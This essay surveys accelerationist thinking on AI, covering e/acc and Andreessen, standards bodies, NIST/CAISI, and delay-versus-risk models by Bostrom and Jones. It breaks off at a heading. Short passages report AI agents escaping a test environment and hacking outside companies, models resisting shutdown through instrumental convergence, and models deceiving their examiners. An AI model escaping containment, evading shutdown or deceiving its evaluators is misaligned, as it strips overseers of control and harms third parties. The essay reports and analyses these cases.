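# Accelerationist views on AI development and on who should set technological standards

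## What accelerationism and technological standards mean

Accelerationism, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that people should deliberately speed up the development of technology, especially AI. Accelerationists disagree about who should set technological standards. Some want to leave this to the market alone. Others trust developers to do it, as long as ordinary liability law makes them pay for the harm they cause. Others want the country that leads the field, usually their own, to set the standards.

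"Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints part of the plan with comments by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A year later, 1,224 employees of companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, warned in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" that AI might soon advance faster than people can understand or control it. The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, short of a general halt. The signatories wanted the tools for pacing in place, but Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they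 were not yet asking any company to slow down.

### The word and the movement

"Accelerationism" was a term in cultural theory before it had much to do with AI policy. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick who read French philosophy alongside cyberpunk novels. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had wondered in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) whether the revolutionary course might be to push market forces further instead of withdrawing from them. Land extended this idea, arguing that capitalism runs by itself, dissolves whatever social order it meets and ends in machine intelligence that supersedes the human species. The group celebrated the irrelevance of human choice to this process.

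The name came from an opponent. The critic Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, claims to have coined it, and Benjamin Noys did put it into circulation with a hostile book in 2010, though the word also turns up in a science fiction novel of 1967. A left-wing version followed. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued in a manifesto of 2013 that the left should take over the technology and infrastructure that capitalism had built, automate work, and so get past capitalism altogether. Noys defines the whole movement by that goal, as an embrace of technology meant "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". Land had meanwhile moved to the right, and came to prefer states run like companies to democracies. (Far-right extremists also use the word, for violence meant to hasten the collapse of society, a usage with no bearing on who should set standards for AI.)

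Today's AI accelerationists hardly fit Noys's definition, since most of them want more capitalism, not a way out of it. Their movement began online in May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts the dangers of AI among its main causes. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In a March 2023 conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled meeting another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, in Twitter's audio rooms, where they and a few others bonded over making fun of effective altruists and AI safety.

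Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory two months after the announcement, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, taking what they called a physics-first view. They start from a thermodynamic claim, that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, and build up from there to life, intelligence, companies and markets. They describe capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that finds resources and uses them to grow civilisation. They therefore expect competition to do better than control from the top.

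The main idea the founders of e/acc kept is capitalism as intelligence, which a footnote credits to Land. They also kept the suspicion of anyone who tries to steer the process, and Land's lack of attachment to the human form. Beff writes as a "post-humanist" who expects intelligence to move to non-biological substrates. The founders dropped the left's hope of leaving capitalism behind and replaced most of the French philosophy with physics. The Warwick group enjoyed the thought of human obsolescence, while e/acc's followers tell each other to build things.

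Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, brought the message to a much larger audience in 2023 with two essays, "Why AI Will Save the World" and "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The manifesto lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". But Andreessen describes AI as a tool that people own and control, so the movement had largely lost its post-human ideas by the time it reached business leaders. Readers could accept the remaining case for growth, markets and light regulation without taking a position on the movement's thermodynamic arguments.

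Noys sees e/acc as the return of right-wing accelerationism, though its supporters might not recognise themselves in that description. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. The poll is thin evidence, and Noys's point concerns where the ideas come from rather than how their holders vote. The article also reports that, contrary to a more common misreading, both founders have repeatedly said they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering". They object to fear as a guide to policy, and to the people who would gain power from it.

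National accelerationism is a convenient name for a different strand, the view that one's own country must develop AI fastest so that it, and not a rival, shapes the technology worldwide. The Action Plan is the clearest official statement of this view. It relies on the state to promote exports, restrict chip sales to rivals and lobby in international bodies. An e/acc purist ought to find some of that uncomfortable. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed another variant, defensive accelerationism or d/acc, which would speed up protective technologies ahead of threatening ones.

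The accelerationist label is a poor guide to someone's views on pacing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "a leading proponent of AI acceleration". Yet after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into outside companies, Altman said it may become necessary to pace AI development so society has time to prepare. Thezvi records that one OpenAI employee who signed the letter, posting as viemccoy, promised "my accelerationist followers" to fight against any permanent pause.

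### Four things people call a standard

A technical standard is a published specification, agreed in a standards body, that lets one party build to it and another check the result. ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in 2023, is an example from AI: it sets out how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses, and auditors can certify a company against it. The Action Plan contains several requests for standards of this kind. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) picks out, among others, technical standards for high-security AI data centres and minimum quality standards for the scientific data that goes into training models. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates standards work in the United States.)

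A de facto standard is a technology that becomes the common choice because so many people use it, without a committee having to approve it. One example is CUDA, the software platform through which most AI developers program Nvidia's chips. The White House meant this kind of standard when it predicted that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, could become "global standards" in parts of business and research. Caleb Withers, one of the researchers commenting for CNAS, added that Chinese open-weight models were then ahead of American ones in both capability and use.

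A safety standard is a requirement for how an AI system must behave or be tested or secured. Some standards are voluntary. OpenAI has a policy that defines a "critical" level of risk, and Nolan reports that the company has pledged to pause development at that level until it can build better controls. Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that President Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves. Other standards are legal duties, and accelerationists usually mean these when they complain about standards. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, promised in June 2025 that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The sentence before it was about censorship and regulation, so he clearly didn't mean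 technical standards such as file formats.

People also use "standards" to mean the values built into a system, which determine what a chatbot will discuss, whose version of a disputed event it gives, and what it counts as neutral. The Action Plan calls for open models "founded on American values", federal contracts only for language models free of "top-down ideological bias", and tests of Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. These requirements are hard to write as a specification. Withers pointed out that people can disagree about what counts as bias, and that a model may pick up a political leaning from its training data without anyone choosing it.

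Accelerationists move between these senses, often within a page. The White House sentence about the largest AI ecosystem is most plausible as a claim about de facto standards, since a country whose companies supply most of the world's AI will supply most of what becomes customary. The wording also varies. On the government's website, the *AI Action Plan* says the winner will set "the global standards", without the word "AI". The summary of *America's AI Action Plan* on the same site lists "standards" beside AI systems and hardware among the things America should spread throughout the world. The full text adds a complaint that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition in international bodies. That complaint concerns technical standards and the values behind them, and companies seek that kind of influence by sending people to meetings.

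The e/acc founders make a similar move from the other side. The rules from above that they object to are safety standards. They trust the market to sort things out, but the market will produce de facto standards, and the most popular system may not have been adequately tested.

These senses are connected. A de facto standard can become a technical one, as Adobe's PDF format did when ISO adopted it in 2008, and a company with a dominant product can afford to send many engineers to committees. But even if the country with the biggest AI industry supplies the most popular models, its government won't necessarily win votes in a standards body, and its safety practices and values won't necessarily spread. The spread of values is especially doubtful with open-weight models, because users can retrain them. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS commentators, wants the US government to support people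 who already retrain Chinese models to remove the censorship.

### How a technical standard comes about

Most international technical standards for AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) represents the United States.

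An ISO standard starts as a proposal, typically from a national body. The proposal goes ahead if two thirds of the committee's participating members who vote support it and enough of them promise to send experts. Each country has one vote, however large its industry. A working group then writes a draft, and the committee comments on it and revises it until it reaches consensus. By consensus, ISO means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a point of substance, so unanimity isn't required. The draft then goes to all the national members, and it is published if two thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The process commonly takes about three years, during which several generations of AI models appear, so accelerationists are not the only people impatient with it.

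Other standards bodies give power to different people. The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, are governments, although companies can join its technical groups and submit drafts. The White House named the ITU among the bodies whose AI proposals it distrusts. In the IEEE, a professional association of engineers best known in this field for the Wi-Fi standards, either individuals or companies vote, and ballots require 75% approval.

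Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard, but it gains force when something binding, most obviously a law, refers to it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for the purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its approach is sufficient. Texas offers a defence to companies that substantially comply with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

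A contract can do the same between buyer and seller. The Action Plan relies heavily on this route, considering that the administration dislikes regulation. It would have federal agencies buy language models only from developers who meet the test of objectivity, and would support export deals that satisfy "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". A developer can ignore such terms if it is willing to lose the business.

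After something has gone wrong, a judge or jury deciding whether a company was negligent can treat a published standard as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care requires. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a precaution. The case matters for accelerationists who would rely on liability law instead of regulation, because it allows courts to demand more than developers have agreed among themselves.

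### NIST and CAISI

NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, began in 1901 as a national measurement laboratory. It conducts measurements, publishes guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards, but it does not regulate AI companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a list of practices that no federal law requires private companies to adopt. The framework still matters enough that the Action Plan orders a revision to remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

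The NIST unit that deals most directly with frontier AI began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. In autumn 2026 Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's web page for the unit is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

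Despite its name, CAISI is more a testing laboratory than a standards body. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for demonstrable dangers, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes evaluations of several Chinese models, an agreement to help test AI systems that federal agencies buy, and a draft guide on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February 2027.

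CAISI is supposed to promote American models as well as look for dangers in them. The Department of Commerce instructed it in 2025 to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Two of the five focus areas in a presentation by NIST (2026) concern getting American AI adopted at home and abroad, and a third is tracking the competition with China. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained to Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI lacked permanent leadership, its new head having been ousted in April after four days, and that it had recently stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026).

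The testing agreements are voluntary, so a poor result does not by itself keep a model off the market. The government has used other powers to do that. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. Nolan wrote that the administration did this "with few rules or transparency".

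## The case for building AI as fast as possible

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, but accelerationists count any such delay as a loss, whoever orders it. The founders of e/acc argue that their thermodynamic picture of the universe implies a duty to accelerate. Marc Andreessen's argument is about human welfare and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that technology makes people richer and healthier and that AI will speed up technology, so delaying AI leads to preventable deaths.

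### From thermodynamics to a duty

Beff and bayeslord called their *Notes* "quickly put together", and the text skips some steps. Written out in order, the argument runs:

1. Matter with an outside supply of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and use up more of that energy. This is "dissipative adaptation".
2. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder).
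3. Life, evolution, intelligence, companies and capitalism all come out of this tendency, at different scales and speeds.
4. So the future leans towards bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
5. People should lean the same way and speed the process up.

The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England. He started from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the chance of a process with the chance of the same process running backwards:

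P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^S

Here S is the entropy that the process adds to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction warms the cloth slightly. For the ball to start rolling again by itself, the atoms of the cloth would all have to push it in the same direction, turning that heat back into motion. The laws of physics allow this, but S is so large that nobody will ever see it happen.

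England then compared two end states that a system could reach from the same starting point. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a close reading of his paper posted on the forum LessWrong, identifies four terms that make one end state more likely than another: it is closer to thermal equilibrium, the system can return from it to the starting point more easily, reaching it uses up more work on average, and that amount varies little between routes. The dissipative adaptation described in the *Notes* is only the third term. That term determines which end state is more likely only when the other three are equal, and there is no general reason why they should be.

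The LessWrong post identifies no mistake in England's derivation but many problems with how accelerationists use it. The equation covers systems that exchange heat with their surroundings while an outside force does work on them. The Earth qualifies because it receives sunlight and releases heat into space. But premise 2 is about the universe as a whole, which does not qualify, as far as anyone knows, because nothing outside it supplies energy.

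The equation predicts very little, even for a planet. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. Forests absorb more light than pale sand, but so do lifeless dark surfaces such as car parks. Mercury absorbs and emits roughly as much solar energy as the Earth, and nothing lives there. Whether life arises depends on chemistry, which enters through the equation's other terms, and nobody can calculate those for a planet without working out all the chemistry first.

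A world that falls into a lifeless state may also stay there for any length of time that matters, however much energy a living one would have used. England estimated the entropy that an *E. coli* bacterium produces when it divides. From his figure, the LessWrong author calculates that if bacteria had covered every planet in the Milky Way since the beginning of the universe, two cells would never have merged back into one. Premise 4 leaves out the possibility of getting stuck in a lifeless state, though a civilisation can destroy itself without breaking any law of thermodynamics.

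If the goal were to increase entropy, intelligence would be a poor way to do it. Most of the entropy in the observable universe is in the cosmic event horizon, and most of the rest is in black holes. Stars have about 44 orders of magnitude less entropy than the horizon. Dropping a bacterial colony's food into an ordinary black hole would produce more entropy than letting the bacteria breed on it for any number of generations.

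The founders of e/acc could answer that they never wanted entropy for its own sake, since they also write of converting free energy "to utility". But utility is not a quantity in thermodynamics, so they can't use England's equation to work out what a civilisation should turn energy into. They need a separate view about what is worth having.

Premise 5 would not follow from premise 4 even if the physics were correct. One reader replied under the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The LessWrong author points out that infant death was also natural, and people fought it anyway. People falling from an aeroplane can't choose whether gravity affects them, so if people can choose whether to go along with this tendency, it can't be very strong.

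One can still argue, more modestly, that civilisations that stop growing may lose out to those that don't. The *Notes* warn that holding humanity in a static equilibrium is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". That would give people a reason to want growth, but whether it is also a reason to want AI as fast as possible depends on whether they expect to be among the survivors.

The founders have post-human leanings and are relaxed about humanity being succeeded by other forms of intelligence. They compare attachment to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and argue that we would not be here if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors. They also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think without feeling anything, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this beyond the guess that consciousness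 appears once a mind gets big enough. If the guess is wrong, the process could end in a vast civilisation with no conscious beings in it.

Many who favour fast AI do not want it to replace humanity. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that the machinery of markets and technology "serves us", and looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. Cures, higher wages and cheaper goods are reasons to build AI only if there are humans to benefit from them.

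Extropic, the company Verdon co-founded, showed its first hardware in October 2025. Its chips use the random thermal noise in circuits for calculations that many AI methods need, and are meant to reduce the energy AI consumes. Someone who valued energy use in itself would have no reason to reduce it, though Verdon could reply that people do more computing when it is cheaper.

### Growth, intelligence and lives

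Andreessen's other argument starts from the belief that "everything good is downstream of growth". In the manifesto, growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology, which comes from intelligence. In "Why AI Will Save the World", which his firm a16z published four months before the manifesto, Andreessen lists areas where smarter people tend to do better, from health and income to bringing up children. He argues that AI would improve all these outcomes by augmenting everyone's intelligence, which makes developing it "a moral obligation".

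Some of his numbers are shaky. He credits human intelligence with raising living standards "on the order of 10,000X" in 4,000 years, whereas economic historians' usual estimates of income per head would suggest a gain nearer twentyfold. (The true gain is probably larger, because those estimates account poorly for new goods such as antibiotics.) He has better support in William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. If AI resembles past inventions, a company that slows down loses far less in profit than everyone else loses. But Nordhaus's figure is an average for past innovation, and it doesn't subtract the damage a technology may do to bystanders.

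O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reject the first premise. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that once people's needs are met, extra income adds little to their wellbeing while extra output still uses energy and materials. They also fear that AI trained in an economy devoted to endless growth would pursue growth at people's expense. This is a serious objection to Andreessen's promise of goods "as cheap as pencils". It is much weaker against his promise of cures, and O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could dramatically improve health.

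Andreessen's best-known claim also concerns medicine. He writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls the deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder".

Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* likewise accused Andreessen of arguing against a straw man. The reply is partly right, because a pause on frontier models would not affect a hospital's scan-reading software. But many people expect the largest medical advances to come from general systems that can do research themselves, and pausing those would delay some cures.

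The word "murder" is harder to defend. Murder requires an intention to kill, and someone who supports a delay to prevent a larger number of deaths has no such intention. A drug regulator that holds back a medicine for another trial may cause deaths, but people who think so usually call the regulator too cautious. If failing to build a life-saving AI is a form of murder, Andreessen would also have to accept that releasing one that kills people is at least as bad, and *Fortune* asked about the lives that AI could end.

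### Why Andreessen dismisses extinction

He leaves those lives out because he thinks the danger is imaginary. In the a16z essay he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, while AI is code that people own and control. He says it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will" and has no goals.

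A system can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program feels no desire, but it will still take an opponent's queen. Safety researchers worry that a capable system with almost any objective has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it reach the objective. They call this instrumental convergence, and Andreessen doesn't discuss it. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, also by a venture investor, says his sentence about AI not wanting anything contains an unusual number of questionable assumptions. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 weren't alive either. Their escape is evidence against the assumption that people control AI simply because they own it, though it doesn't prove that AI will kill everyone.

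Andreessen's second complaint is that people who warn of human extinction from AI offer no testable hypothesis. Nobody can test extinction directly, just as nobody can test a full-scale nuclear war, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether models deceive their examiners or escape the environments meant to contain them. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), points to growing evidence that models have some awareness of their situation, which could help a dangerous model hide that it is dangerous. Andreessen also names no finding that would change his mind. He does ask how anyone would know that they were entering "a danger zone". Supporters of pacing need to answer that, because otherwise they can't say when to slow down or when to resume.

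The rest of his case concerns motives. He describes the worry about AI as a moral panic, compares it to doomsday cults, and says that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". As an investor in AI companies, he has motives too, and neither side's motives settle whether the worry is justified. O'Neill and colleagues cite a large survey of computer scientists in which about two thirds thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, but 38% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. These are opinions, and nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, but they suggest that the worry has spread well beyond any cult-like group in California.

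Andreessen has shown little sign of softening his views. His firm was an early backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict AI rules. On 1 January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation from October 2023.

### What a year of delay costs

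Anyone who thinks AI might cause human extinction has to weigh the deaths a delay would cause against those it might prevent. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If AI would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of 0.75% of the people now living. If the extra year also made AI safer, each percentage point cut from the risk of extinction would save an average of 80 million people, or 1% of everyone. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

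That threshold is close to a maximum, because AI will not prevent every death. If it could prevent a share f of them, the delay pays when

cut in extinction risk > f × 0.75 percentage points

People disagree most about how much of the risk a year of work would remove. For each of three guesses, the table gives the starting risk above which a one-year delay would do more good than harm.

| Share of deaths AI could prevent | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) | Starting risk needed if a year removes 1% of it | If a year removes 10% | If a year removes half |
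|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 75% | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 37.5% | 3.75% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 0.075 | 7.5% | 0.75% | 0.15% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should favor a year's delay even if AI could prevent every death. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and has the same view of safety work should reject the delay if AI could prevent more than about a quarter of deaths. An accelerationist who believes that people learn to make AI safe only by building it would use the column where a year removes 1% of the risk, which shows that hardly any delay is worthwhile.

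Slow clinical trials don't necessarily reduce the harm from delaying AI. If cures take ten years to reach patients, a year's delay in AI still makes them arrive a year later, and roughly the same number of people miss out, only at a later date. The harm is smaller if trials limit how many drugs reach patients, because another year of better AI would then only add to the drugs waiting to be tested.

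Counting years of life instead of lives lowers the threshold in all but the most hopeful cases, because people who die of disease today are mostly old. If AI prevented half of all deaths and gave each person it saved another 15 years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would drop from 0.375 points to about 0.14.

All of this assumes that a delay reduces the risk of extinction. A delay might instead increase it, by leaving the work to less careful developers or by leaving the world longer without AI's help against other dangers. In that case, the delay would both postpone AI's benefits and make extinction more likely.

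### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has worked the problem out at much greater length. Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make AI extinction a respectable worry, and Haggstrom reports that the paper came as a shock to people who knew him for that. He likens building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The average person alive has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it now raises life expectancy when

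(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true for any x below about 97%. The 97% is a break-even point on these assumptions, and Bostrom does not offer it as an acceptable level of danger. It depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would give a limit of 33%.

A choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk each year and looks for the best moment to launch. In the simplest version, the best wait in years is

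t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Among the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a starting risk of 20% that shrinks by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about eight months. A starting risk of 50% justifies 9.4 years. Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch, because waiting either achieves nothing or soon finishes the job. Discounting the future can reverse the answer entirely. At a risk of 50% with no safety progress at all, the simple model favours launching at once, and a discount rate of 3% a year changes that to never.

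One simplification makes the short waits in Bostrom's model too short. He assumes a constant death rate, so to give people 40 remaining years he has to set that rate, m₀, at 2.5% a year. Only about 0.75% of living people die each year, because most deaths come late in life. With 0.75% in his formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat lower, since death rates among people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

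Later versions of the argument separate how fast to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can, from whether to pause once it exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore argues that in many cases it makes sense to reach AGI quickly and then delay full deployment for some months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a more careful accelerationism than Andreessen's, and it only works if somebody is able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is ahead by a few months at most, so a developer that paused alone would soon lose its lead.

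He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military work. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban might become permanent because each generation finds its own reasons to wait. He gives no probabilities for these, and his paper does not recommend a policy.

### Riches or cures

Andreessen promises that AI will bring both abundance and longer lives, and it matters a good deal which of them it delivers. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asked when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In slides presenting the findings, Jones (2025) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone.

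The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and people should accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for the growth. If γ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people get, and the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. People who already live well would gain more from extra years of life than from, in Jones's example, a fourth flat-screen television.

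If AI also halves death rates, however, even people with γ at 3 should accept a risk of about 25%, because to them a death from AI is no worse than a death from cancer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the cures. Andreessen's belief that human wants are infinite amounts to assuming a low γ, and without that assumption, the case for abundance justifies only a small risk.

Besides speeding up or delaying AI, society can spend money on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones uses the value people place on their own lives to estimate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's average income in the United States. In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk was justified, even when he gave no weight to future generations. An accelerationist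 who accepts Jones's reasoning about cures has no obvious reason to reject his reasoning about safety.

### Future people, and who agrees to the gamble

So far only people alive today have counted. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, whereas a year's delay would mostly make them wait. If future people together matter w times as much as the present population, and the delay costs them nothing, it pays when

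cut in extinction risk > f × 0.75 / (1 + w) percentage points

With w at 9, the highest threshold falls from 0.75 points to 0.075. With w at 999, it falls to 0.00075, so almost any real gain in safety justifies a year's wait. Bostrom similarly showed in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The two accelerationist arguments are connected here, because someone who counts machine successors as future people, as the e/acc founders seem to, may see little loss in a future without humans. In that case, giving more weight to the future no longer favours caution.

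Haggstrom strongly objects to Bostrom leaving the question of future generations for a later paper. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this viewpoint all things considered, and that it is one element of a more complicated ethics. A critic there expected people to quote the surgery comparison anyway, as a general argument for speed.

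Haggstrom's other objection is about consent, which surgeons get from their patients before operating. He suspects that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and that delay risks their lives too. But the people who make the decision may not be acting on behalf of either these groups or those appalled by the risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a rational bet for humanity, and that selfish actors who cared about their own survival should accept even larger ones. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but no existing institution could ask them.

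## The argument that competition should set the standards

Libertarian accelerationists think nobody should choose standards for AI in advance. Developers should try different approaches, customers should pick among them, and courts should make companies pay for the damage they cause. Safety standards would then develop from customers' demands and jury verdicts. Libertarian accelerationists also don't want a global vote on superintelligence, or any authority that could hold one.

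### Variety and selection

The founders of e/acc borrow their argument for competition from biology. Beff and bayeslord base their preference for high-variance markets on a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930, which biologists call the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simplest form it is:

rate of increase in mean fitness = variance in fitness

Fitness means how fast a type of organism multiplies, and variance measures how widely the types differ. (Fisher's own version covers only genetic variance and the part of the change that natural selection causes, so mean fitness can still fall if, say, the climate gets worse.)

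Suppose two AI products split a market equally. Product A's customer base grows at 30% a year and product B's at 10%, so the mean is 20%. Each product is 10 points from the mean, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, and mean growth should rise by about one percentage point a year. After a year, A has 55% of the customers and the mean is 21%. Neither product has improved, and the mean rose only because A now has a larger share of the market.

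After about eleven years, A has 90% of the customers, the variance has fallen to 0.0036, and the mean rises by only a third of a point a year. The mean stops rising once B disappears. Selection uses up variety, so a market needs a steady supply of new products, and Beff and bayeslord can fairly complain that a regulator who forbids experiments cuts off that supply. But a dominant company or a universally adopted de facto standard can cut it off too, so the theorem doesn't show that a regulator is worse than a monopolist.

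The theorem is also indifferent to why A grows faster. Perhaps its maker skips the safety testing, and each customer of A does $5 of damage a year to other people, against $1 for each customer of B. The average damage starts at $3 per customer and reaches $4.60 by the time A has 90% of the market. Fitness rises exactly as Fisher predicted, and bystanders are worse off. A more general result, which George Price published in 1970, covers this case. If each product's harm per customer stays fixed, then

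rate of change in average harm = covariance between harm and growth

Competition makes AI safer if the more harmful products grow more slowly, and more dangerous if they grow faster. Which of these happens is a question about markets, not biology. When a product hurts its own customers, they have a reason to leave, so more harmful products should usually grow more slowly. When the harm falls on other people, more harmful products can easily grow faster, because customers of safer products pay for precautions that protect somebody else.

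Selection also works only if failures drop out while everything else continues. This reasonably describes what happens with bad chatbots, but if one failure ended the whole process, nothing would be left to select.

In a footnote to the *Notes*, the founders extend the argument to rules. They imagine an archipelago of "network states", communities with different systems of government that compete for members and capital until several workable models emerge. For AI, many places would try different safety rules and copy the ones that worked. This is more attractive than having no rules, since people could compare results. It fails when harm crosses borders, because a place with lax rules can attract developers while its neighbours suffer part of the damage.

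### What a regulator can know

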